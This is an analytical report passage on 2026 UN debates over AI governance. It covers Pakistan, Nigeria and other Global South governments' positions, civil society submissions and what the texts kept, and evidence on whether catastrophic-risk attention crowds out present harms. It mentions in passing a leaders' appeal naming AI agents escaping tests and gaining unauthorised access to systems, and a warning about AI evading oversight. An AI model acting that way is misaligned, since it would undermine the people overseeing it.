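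Pakistan gave the fullest answer. Ishaq Dar, the deputy prime minister and foreign minister, told the Security Council that humans must keep control at every stage and limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. This went further than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, whose signatories did not ask for a limit on speed. But Dar also said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", warning that a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion if a few set the pace and restricted everyone else. Uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, he said, so a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage it. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives a long account of the speech.

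Dar's two points are consistent, because officials could use "pacing" to describe different ways of slowing AI down, and these would affect a country like Pakistan differently. Suppose the best model that Pakistani engineers can build is two years behind those of the leading companies. If the leaders stop for a year and the engineers keep working at their usual speed, the gap shrinks to one year. But if governments enforce the stop by restricting chips and withdrawing downloadable models, the Pakistani engineers have to stop too, and the gap stays at two years or grows.

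His fear also had some basis, because developers were already restricting their strongest cybersecurity models to chosen partners, as the UN panel had noted. There may be good reasons to keep a hacking tool from the public, but that would shut out both criminals and a Pakistani hospital whose software the tool could repair. Pakistan had another partner as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed and 29 countries agreed in July to establish.

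South Africa supported limits on AI and also demanded access to it. Three days after the launch of the appeal that Ramaphosa had signed, Ronald Lamola, the foreign minister, told the Assembly that Africa "must have a stake" in shaping the rules. He tied this to the continent's minerals, which he wanted Africans to process at home. South Africa differed from Pakistan mainly in trust, since both wanted control over frontier AI and neither wanted rich countries to own it.

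The most quoted line of the week came from Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its promise for health care, education, farming and government. He was rejecting fear as a starting point, but not necessarily every test or safeguard. Nigeria had endorsed the Seoul ministers' warning about AI that evades oversight, and Iluobe and Selvan had graded its national strategy "High" on safety.

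The expected economic gains help to explain the tone. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). In July Nigeria had joined a commission of political leaders and technology executives whose priority was connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline. A government that expects growth from AI may take calls to slow frontier development as calls to delay hospitals and schools. But the appeal's tests would apply to new frontier models, and most farm advice or school software in Nigeria could run on models that companies have already released.

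Argentina's President Javier Milei objected to letting officials control innovation, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and no regulation in advance. If limited liability means a company owes less when its agent causes damage, the person harmed would bear more of the loss. Milei's position is therefore hard to reconcile with concern about either catastrophic risk or deployment harms. Nigeria's position does not have this problem, because Shettima did not promise to leave AI companies alone.

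The other four concentrated on power and access. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", and Bangladesh's Tarique Rahman repeated this almost word for word a day later. Suminwa Tuluka also backed the Geneva Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building, and linked AI to minerals such as cobalt. In the Security Council, her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to receiving standards that developing countries had little part in writing. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop and deploy AI according to its own priorities.

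Mottley's demand applies to safety rules as much as to trade rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that his country would use its G20 presidency next year to seek one set of global AI principles and standards. Barbados does not belong to the G20, so it would have no vote on those principles even if other states adopted them as global ones.

### The harms they named and left out

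Geo News reports that Dar named misinformation, fake news and cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, as dangers that AI is making worse. He also raised military miscalculation and the shrinking time for decisions in a crisis. Of the eight governments, Pakistan was the most specific about present harms and also discussed frontier risk at the greatest length. Dar did not treat the two as competing concerns, perhaps because cyberattacks are both a present harm and a frontier risk.

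The other reported passages contain much less. Shettima mentioned war. Khalilur Rahman, Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the Assembly's debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it does harm. His questions resemble the UN advisory body's plan to start from vulnerability, but he did not ask them about a particular system. Nobody in these passages mentioned biased credit scoring, faulty translations of medical advice or wrongful exclusion from public services.

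Nobody mentioned surveillance by states, although it is one of the best-documented uses of AI against citizens. In the Pulse Check, experts outside the Western group had worried about it more than about loss of control. Governments probably left it out for the same reason the African Union dropped its recommendation on surveillance, which is that governments buy the surveillance cameras. The co-chairs in Geneva recorded agreement on human rights in general and on children in particular. Governments can promise to protect children without accusing themselves, because the wrongdoer is usually a company or a criminal.

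Another possible explanation is that the September debate was about frontier AI and speakers kept to the subject. The 22 leaders, most of them European, who set out that subject in their appeal also left out surveillance. They named the escape of AI agents from tests and unauthorised access to real systems, but their only reference to harm from deployment was a reminder that AI use must respect international law. So the omission was not limited to the Global South. But speakers did leave the subject to discuss cobalt, skills and technology transfer, and none of the eight did so to discuss police cameras.

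Kenya's President Ruto signed an appeal for independent evaluators to get enough access to frontier models before release. Such appeals can leave out far less advanced systems like the Kenyan government's own insurance model, which nobody would have to test even if companies and governments met every request.

Pakistan spoke at the Security Council again in November, this time about weapons. Its envoy said that decisions on nuclear arms must stay under human control and that current wars were becoming a testing ground for AI-enabled targeting, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The Council can discuss military AI, which the Dialogue cannot, but it has only 15 members, and Barbados, which wants every state to help write the rules, is not one of them.

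### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors as co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, will therefore help decide how governments discuss AI. The Panel planned its second meeting in person for Barbados in November.

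The co-chairs could start with Bogantes Zamora's list, since governments could agree on common terms for incidents and on methods for multilingual testing without settling the argument about frontier AI. After the September debate, they also face the harder choice of whether to keep safety and the AI divide in separate sessions. If they do, neither session will cover Pakistan's question about who controls the pace, and it will again go unaddressed.

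The next session of the Dialogue may be governments' last chance to rearrange the agenda. The General Assembly gave the scientific panel a three-year term, but it has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

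## Civil society submissions and what became of them

None of the eight governments mentioned police cameras or wrongful exclusion from public services in the reported passages of their September speeches. Groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America had raised both with the UN in a joint statement on 3 July, three days before the Geneva Dialogue opened. Several civil society coalitions had also sent the organisers long written submissions, which anyone can compare with the texts that followed.

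### How a submission works

The Dialogue's co-chairs asked for written input in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The United Nations' *FAQ* gives 30 April as the closing date, so respondents had six weeks, compared with the one week the African Union had allowed. Three of the coalitions' submissions are dated 7 May, so the organisers may have accepted late ones.

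The form had ten open questions, with answers limited to 300 words each, and invited respondents to pick up to four of the seven themes that the General Assembly had chosen. Respondents could name any harm, unlike the experts who rated a fixed list of 14 for the UN advisory body. But none of the seven themes mentioned work, gender or the environment, so the coalitions raised all three under a question about missing issues.

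*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the UN received 1,532 submissions, that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Even if every respondent had used the full word limit, the total would have been about 4.6 million words, which one person could read in about eight weeks of full-time work. The co-chairs had a secretariat drawn from four UN offices, so its staff could have read everything before the meeting.

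The UN published the submissions and says they informed the agenda, but it describes no duty to explain which ones the organisers used. The co-chairs had also circulated a draft of the Dialogue's four themes in April, before the deadline. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for regular reports on what the organisers had received and whether they had used it. Without such reports, a group whose demand is left out cannot tell whether the organisers rejected or overlooked it.

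For the Global Digital Compact, the UN asked outsiders in 2023 which principles and commitments to include, and governments then negotiated the text through several drafts. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition from the Global South, urged governments to reject the "equal footing" model, in which companies take part on the same terms as governments. The third revision did not go that far, but said governments should work with companies, civil society and others "within their respective roles and responsibilities". Southern groups defended that draft in a statement on the website of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), but said they would have liked much deeper consultation.

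### Whom the coalitions represent

The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance has 26 in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The Global Digital Rights Coalition has 25 members from richer and poorer countries. One member, APC, is a network of 73 organisations and 44 associates active in more than 60 countries.

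Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) is a joint project of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi. The UN uses "multistakeholder" for processes that include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. CCG and GNI (2026) based their submission on six events on four continents and two days of meetings alongside the New Delhi summit. Its endorsers included groups from Burundi, Ecuador, The Gambia, Indonesia and Nepal, and GNI's 125 members, which include companies and investors.

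The four submissions represent fewer than four independent opinions because these coalitions overlap a good deal. GNI and CCG also belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, and TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, belongs to both GNI and the Global South Alliance. The Alliance and the Digital Rights Coalition also use nearly the same sentence about grounding AI governance in "lived realities".

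The members are mostly digital rights, media and research organisations. They often speak for people who are not members, such as data workers, who label the examples that AI systems learn from. The Digital Rights Coalition wants labour organisations to take part in the Dialogue, but none of its 25 members is a trade union.

None of the four submissions lists the funders of the groups behind it. The UN names the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as the donors that helped selected participants from developing countries attend in Geneva.

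### What the coalitions fear and want

CIPESA (2026), an East and Southern African policy organisation, published the full joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The two coalitions argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while the South supplies cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They say international declarations play down human rights violations, damage to democracy and discrimination by automated systems in public services.

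They make five demands, including an end to "AI extractivism", their name for this pattern. They want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle from climate agreements that all countries share a duty but richer ones owe more. They also call for community rights over data and a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that researchers in poorer countries do not depend on private cloud companies.

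The fifth demand, on corporate impunity, proposes the firmest rules. The two coalitions want a binding UN treaty on transnational companies and a global moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Their examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons fell outside the Dialogue's mandate, which excludes military AI.

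Raman Jit Singh Chima spoke for APC on the second day in Geneva. In the published address (APC, 2026), he said he felt "a bit uneasy" and argued that the development of AI was not inevitable and that governments were under pressure to design institutions for AI while still trying to get digital governance right. APC's wider priorities that week were community-run internet access, corporate accountability, gender equality and the environment, according to its *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026).

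The table compares the main documents, including a report that five coalitions published after the Dialogue.

| Document | Harms it names | Catastrophic risk | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 3 July | Exploited labour, use of land and water, discrimination in public services | Not mentioned | Moratorium, treaty on companies, public computing |
| Global South Alliance, 30 April | Untested AI in countries without rules, exploited data workers, stereotypes about Indigenous cultures | Sets "hypothetical future risks" against present harms | Agreed red lines, funding with public tracking |
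| Global Digital Justice Forum, 7 May | Sexual deepfakes, ecological damage, uncompensated use of local knowledge | Cites the *International AI Safety Report* in support of precaution | Binding standards, audits, moratoriums |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition, 7 May | Exploited data workers, sexual deepfakes, bias | Sets "hypothetical future risks" against present harms | Red lines, human rights assessments |
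| CCG and GNI, 7 May | Exploited data workers, discrimination, security flaws | Asks the UN to "move beyond" frontier risks | Incident reports, audits, funding |
| Five coalitions, 31 July | Surveillance, gender-based violence, decisions that nobody can challenge | Lists AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Prohibitions, remedies, impact assessments |

In the spring, most of the coalitions treated catastrophic risk as a distraction. The Global South Alliance wanted the Dialogue to leave behind past summits' "narrow focus" on AI safety. CCG and GNI wanted it to move beyond nuclear and biological risks and give more attention to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. The Global Digital Justice Forum instead cited the evidence that Bengio and colleagues had gathered on frontier AI, and concluded that voluntary safety commitments had failed.

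By the end of July, all four had joined a report that placed AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction on the same list of red lines as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The Global Network Initiative, which published the report, wanted the co-chairs to include that list in their summary. A ban can cover both kinds of harm, but a short meeting or a small research budget forces people to choose between them. The other July requests were similar. Global Partners Digital (2026), a member of the Digital Rights Coalition, asked the UN's scientific panel to prioritise evidence on "high-risk AI capabilities and uses". Participants at a MAP-AI meeting in Geneva wanted developers to be obliged to keep AI controllable, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

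### Where the coalitions disagree

The coalitions disagree about the role of companies. CCG and GNI propose "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. The Global South Alliance wants the UN to separate civil society from other "non-state stakeholders", because a small campaign group and a technology company do not have equal power. The Global Digital Justice Forum goes furthest and wants binding public standards instead of voluntary commitments.

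They also disagree about how far to trust governments. The Forum wants innovation to respect the "full sovereignty" of nations and peoples, and recommends a statement by BRICS leaders as a model. The Digital Rights Coalition relies on human rights law and the Council of Europe's AI convention. These positions conflict when a government is the problem, as with surveillance. The Forum also supports moratoriums on high-risk systems, which would restrict governments as well as companies, but it does not explain whether sovereignty or these restrictions should take priority.

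They also disagree about access to AI. In MAP-AI's oral input to the consultation, Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues asked governments to commit to using AI as "a primary catalyst" for the UN's development goals. Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access is always desirable. They call AI a "brittle and risky technology" and want governments to ask who profits from its spread and whether it works in development projects.

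Paraguay's technology ministry told Congress that the country should try regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new services under relaxed rules, before passing laws on AI. Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis of TEDIC objected that the tests would use real people's data without clear protection if something went wrong. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, she bases this objection partly on research by Lucía Camacho, who found that sandboxes in Latin America and Europe rarely address human rights beyond generic references. But Sequera Buzarquis also warns against copying the EU's AI Act without adapting it, while the Global South Alliance lists the Act among useful starting points.

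### What the texts kept

The table below compares six demands with the Compact and the co-chairs' summary. The Compact came about 19 months before the 2026 submissions, so it shows what governments had already accepted when the coalitions wrote. For the summary, the table uses the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. "Dropped" means the text contains nothing specific on the demand.

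| Demand | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Co-chairs' points of agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines or moratoriums | Dropped | Dropped |
| Protection for data workers | Softened: retraining and decent work in general | Dropped |
| Disclosure of environmental costs | Softened: sustainable digital technology, without mandatory reporting | Dropped |
| Remedies for people harmed | Kept in general terms: oversight and remedy mechanisms | Softened: human rights throughout the AI life cycle |
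| Money for capacity | Softened: options for voluntary financing | Kept in general terms: "sustained investment" |
| A role for civil society | Kept in general terms | Kept in general terms |

Red lines did badly despite powerful support. IISD reports that Guterres made them one of his four priorities in Geneva, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. According to eTrade for all, panellists in the human rights session also wanted them. The five coalitions pointed out that a 2024 General Assembly resolution had already called for limits on AI systems that violate human rights.

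Every coalition raised data work, but the demand is almost absent from both texts. Some of the workers label violent images or moderate posts for companies abroad, so a government that wanted to protect them would need those companies' cooperation. General promises to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI do not help these workers, who are employed to train it.

Campaigners have more hope on the environment, because other parts of the UN have taken up their demand for disclosure. CCG and GNI want mandatory reporting, arguing that nobody can properly assess AI's environmental effects until companies disclose them. Guterres has pressed for a UN initiative on environmental transparency, and the scientific panel plans a brief on the subject. The Global South Alliance also suggests using the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty that gives people rights to information, participation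 and justice in environmental matters. Residents could invoke it when a company wants to build a data centre nearby.

The promise about human rights would not give a Kenyan household an effective way to appeal its insurance premium, but the Global South Alliance's more detailed demands might. In its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Alliance calls for money for institutions in developing countries to test AI before governments use it in health, welfare or policing. It also calls for failure rates broken down by language and gender, and clear ways for people to complain and get redress. Sequera adds that one well-documented court case can change practice across an industry, but only if the law allows people to sue.

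In the Compact, governments recognised a UN advisory service on human rights in the digital space that could help. The UN human rights office runs the service, but the five coalitions say the office needs more money to provide it.

### Why the demands were lost

The demand for red lines did not lose its place to catastrophic risk. The co-chairs' points of agreement leave out safety as well.

Consensus drafting explains the Compact well, because a government that disliked a sentence could hold up the whole text. It explains the co-chairs' summary less well, because nobody negotiated that document. López and Tammsaar could have recorded disagreement under each theme, as the Global Digital Justice Forum had asked, but they chose to list points of "emerging convergence". A few governments' objections could keep red lines off such a list, as they may have done with safety.

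Governments' own statements best match the pattern of which civil society priorities were lost. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and a group of governments promoting AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The analysis identifies access to AI as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. Omitting human rights from a statement does not amount to objecting to them, and they still appear in the co-chairs' third point. But the Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for developing countries, did not raise the concern that civil society groups from those countries put first.

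Company influence is harder to establish. Sequera writes that corporate and governmental interests from the Global North captured the AI summits, and that civil society had no seat at the negotiating table in Paris or New Delhi. This is evidence that campaigners were shut out, but not that companies removed their demands. GNI's companies had a chance to comment on the MAP-AI submission, the only one of the four that does not ask for red lines or moratoriums. But the submission does ask for mandatory environmental reporting by AI companies, and GNI also belongs to the coalition that wants red lines. A draft summary containing red lines, together with a company's letter asking the co-chairs to delete them, would be much stronger evidence of company influence.

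Travel costs and visas affect who can speak, but they cannot explain why written demands disappeared, since more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. They matter more once the meeting starts, because a campaigner who cannot get to Geneva cannot answer a minister or talk to the co-chairs in the corridor. The five coalitions asked the organisers to help with visas, settle any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, and provide a way for people who could not attend or take the floor to contribute.

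Some barriers also affect people who stay at home. CCG and GNI estimate that 3 billion people speak none of the UN's six official languages, and want public documents in more languages. The Digital Rights Coalition asked for protection against reprisals, because groups that criticise their own government's cameras face a risk that ministries do not. Sequera proposes confidential channels for organisations in countries that restrict campaigners.

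A demand that survives may still achieve little, because the Dialogue cannot enforce anything. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of these harms. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that need rules, and to give regulators and campaigners practical tools, such as standards that governments can apply when they buy AI.

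The second Dialogue will be in New York, so most participants from the Global South will need American visas. The coalitions have asked the new co-chairs to attend the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2026 and use it to prepare the agenda. If the co-chairs present draft themes there, campaigners can ask them to include data work and remedies before the agenda is settled. In 2026 the draft themes came out before the submission deadline.

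## Does attention to catastrophic risk push out other harms?

By July 2026, coalitions that had called frontier risk a distraction that spring were listing both AI-assisted weapons and mass surveillance as red lines. Adding one harm to a list does not require removing another, but summit programmes, budgets and testing teams have limited room, so attention to one harm may reduce attention to others there even if it does not elsewhere. Crowding out could happen in four places, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

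| Where a harm could lose out | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| People's minds | People who hear about catastrophe worry less about other harms than similar people who do not |
| Agendas and texts | Drafters cut a passage on present harms to make room for frontier risk |
| Money and staff | Funders or ministries move grants or jobs from present harms to catastrophic risk |
| Measurement | Testers drop or postpone a test of everyday harms to build one for catastrophic risk |

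### People's minds

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

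The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

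| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If attention to catastrophic risk distracted people from other harms, the changes would be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42, and the only change that is clearly not due to chance is an increase. The fall just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third study, which was larger. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the third study cannot rule out that British readers came to see immediate harms as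 less serious.

Study 3 was Hoes and Gilardi's own replication, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. All participants lived in the United States or Britain and were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The result may still hold in Lagos or Lima if people there can also worry about one danger without worrying less about another. But a Nigerian who hears the news on the radio in Hausa and has never used a chatbot may react differently to a list of AI harms than an American newspaper reader would. A good test in countries like Nigeria would use local news sources and harms that people recognise, such as mobile money fraud.

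The design also limits what the result can show about Americans. Participants read five headlines once, while a ministry may hear about frontier AI for years. The rating scales let participants rate everything highly, but a finance minister cannot give everything high priority. The first two experiments included a ranking, which forces a choice, but the article tests the distraction claim on the ratings.

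Experts in the Delphi survey chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them over five years. Saeri and colleagues report that 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 per cent disinformation. Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6 per cent. Neither catastrophic risk nor present harm dominated, though few of these experts came from the Global South.

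According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the experiments, goes too far in taking them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

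### What people in Africa, Asia and Latin America worry about

Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one of the few recent surveys centred on Africa and South Asia. The charity ran the survey with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge from 4 to 22 March 2026, and 1,864 young people replied. The researchers' article in Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, covers ten countries in the two regions, with Britain for comparison.

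The respondents who used AI daily worried most about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. In each country, between 32 and 50 per cent were concerned about their future income. Some complained that the tools were "Americanised". A Ugandan respondent said that AI was poor at Luganda spelling and grammar, and so made more mistakes on subjects from her own world. Even so, more than seven in ten respondents from the lower-income countries expected AI to improve their education.

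Two-thirds of the respondents use AI every day, a far higher share than in the general population of these regions, so the results mainly describe well-connected young people. Frequent users worried more than other respondents about almost everything except mental health. Wider use may therefore increase concern, or people who already follow the subject closely may simply be more likely both to use AI and to worry about it.

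A broader poll by the British firm Public First reached more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The most common fears were losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse. These figures combine all 15 countries, so they do not show whether Nigerians or Brazilians share the fear of losing control. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic.

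People can be optimistic about AI's effect on society and still fear for their own jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a survey in which net concern about jobs (the share of people worried minus the share not worried) was +27 in Southeast Asia, +22 in South Asia and −22 in Western Europe. It was +7 in low-income economies and −20 in high-income ones. In Public First's polling about society, respondents in rich countries were gloomier, so the ranking of countries can reverse when pollsters ask about jobs instead.

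Larger surveys exist, but their questions are more general. In 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and their trust in those who regulate it. Its interviews in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and other countries were face to face, so they could include people without internet access. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more trusting of AI and more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, even after allowing for age and education. They are also more likely to consider current safeguards adequate.

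Trust in governments is high in some of these countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 76 per cent of Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans. The young people in the Restless Development survey also wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules. That trust makes it harder to campaign against state surveillance.

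Surveys record only the AI harms that people recognize. A Kenyan household that pays too much for health insurance may blame the ministry and not mention AI, even if an AI system contributed. None of these polls settles whether concern about catastrophic risk displaces other worries, because that would require asking the same people at different times or asking them to divide a fixed sum between harms.

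### Agendas and texts

A summit's agenda is more limited than people's attention, because a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. The *Anthropomorphism* review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that when powerful institutions set the agenda, well-documented harms to people and the environment can fall into a "visibility gap". Britain's choice of frontier AI as the subject at Bletchley Park is the best example among the summits. But no published draft shows anyone cutting a passage on present harms to make room for frontier risk, and the African Union probably cut its text on surveillance for another reason.

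*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by raising hype and investment. That argument requires the talk to have caused the investment, and the investment to have reduced attention to those harms. The paper suggests more simply that ChatGPT made people invest in AI, and that the rapid development that followed made them worry about extinction. It adds that investment and concern about present harms can rise together. It considers the argument stronger when applied to technology executives, because those who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms. But companies also worry publicly about immediate harms that damage their brands.

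This reply addresses hype better than it addresses agenda-setting. A government that invites a hundred people to discuss frontier models can leave loan profiling off the programme without creating any hype. But if the UK had not held the Bletchley summit, loan profiling would not have had a session either.

### Money and staff

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of AI funding for 2025 or 2026 by both type of risk and region. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because funding is the most plausible way for one cause to gain at another's expense.

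A count of funding would need to distinguish a smaller share from a cut. Suppose a foundation gave $10 million to work on biased algorithms in 2022 and nothing to work on catastrophic risk. In 2024 it gives $10 million to work on bias and $40 million to work on catastrophic risk. The share for bias has fallen from 100 to 20 per cent, but researchers on bias still receive the same amount. If the foundation had instead cut their grants to $6 million and its board minutes recorded that the other $4 million went to biosecurity, that would be crowding out.

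The available fragments suggest a different problem, that funders of work on catastrophic risk overlook the Global South too. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, advertised jobs in its programme on global catastrophic risks, and for its posts on AI governance and policy it preferred specialists in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) calls the funder by far the leading grant maker in the field and cites the advertisement as a sign of which regions the field focuses on. Under such a preference, Kenyan experts would be at a disadvantage whether they worked on engineered pathogens or credit scoring.

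Some AI safety funding has gone to work on other harms. Britain announced grants at the Seoul summit for research on AI's effects on society, and Canadian and British funding supported Segun and colleagues' agenda. This money might not have been available without the alarm about frontier AI, though nobody knows what the two governments would have paid for instead.

At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the UN dialogue ended, campaigners, officials and company staff called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide, according to the Global Network Initiative. They also wanted a safety system that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West. Funders could begin at little cost by publishing a list of their grants, with each recipient's country and the harm each grant addresses.

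### What gets measured

The joint tests by AI safety institutes have covered fraud and privacy in Swahili, and no public record shows an institute dropping a test of everyday harms to make way for one on weapons. The neglect of most languages is older and more general than any such displacement. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews evidence that developers still build safety tests mainly for English and a few other well-resourced languages, assuming that safety carries over to the rest. But safeguards weaken sharply when users write in languages with little data or mix two languages in one sentence, as many people do every day. Models can also behave in ways that are harmful in a particular culture while scoring acceptably on standard tests for toxic language.

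Tests for toxic language fit other cultures badly, probably because the people who write them work in English. Fear of bioweapons cannot explain the poor fit, since toxic language is an everyday harm. The same reliance on English weakens protection against catastrophe, because a safeguard that fails when a user mixes Hindi and English may also fail when that user wants help with a pathogen.

Researchers from the Global South are preparing their own account of the missing risks, the *Global South AI Safety Report*, chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI presented an outline at the July meeting in Geneva and plans to publish the first full edition in time for the Swiss summit in 2027. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the report will trace how AI is spreading across these countries, classify the safety harms that depend on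 local conditions, and identify where existing frameworks fall short. It could give ministries evidence that starts from where people use AI, which neither of the two international scientific reports provides.

### Labour, extraction and dependency

Another criticism is that both fear of catastrophe and concern about bias miss the main problem. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) contrasts the agenda of institutions in Western Europe and North America with the writing of scholars and activists aligned with the Global South. In this account, the northern agenda already includes runaway AI, autonomous weapons, damage to democracy, and bias, but it leaves out the economic relationship between the countries that own AI and those that supply or buy it.

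Png describes several parts of that relationship. Low-paid workers, often in the Global South, label the data used to train AI, and some employers have withheld their pay. Mining companies extract the minerals needed for chips and batteries. Foreign companies own most of Africa's submarine cables and data centres, so African governments keep sensitive data about their populations on servers abroad. Companies also test early versions of their systems where the law is weak. Png's example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

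Png therefore warns of a "paradox of participation", in which organisers of a consultation can invite people from every region and still leave money, agendas and decisions in the same hands. Png wants Global South participants to challenge the institutions they join, define harms from their own experience, and build alternatives such as cooperation among southern countries. This paradox helps explain why the coalitions could all raise data work with the UN in 2026 and still see it disappear.

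Later critics connect this history to talk of extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an earlier argument that when wealthy parties in the North stress existential risk, they encourage investment in the digital economy at the expense of people with colonial histories, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example of actual suffering is misinformation that spread in Kenya before large language models existed. The same critics say existential risk should not be played down entirely, and object mainly to ranking it above everything else.

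The timing weakens the claim that attention to catastrophic risk caused these omissions. Png published in June 2022, before ChatGPT and more than a year before the Bletchley Park summit, when international meetings gave catastrophic risk much less attention. If labour and minerals were already missing then, the summits cannot have pushed them out. This objection does not defeat Png's argument, which is about power. A government in Washington or Beijing that gains from cheap labelling and foreign data centres has a reason to keep both off the agenda whether or not anyone fears extinction.

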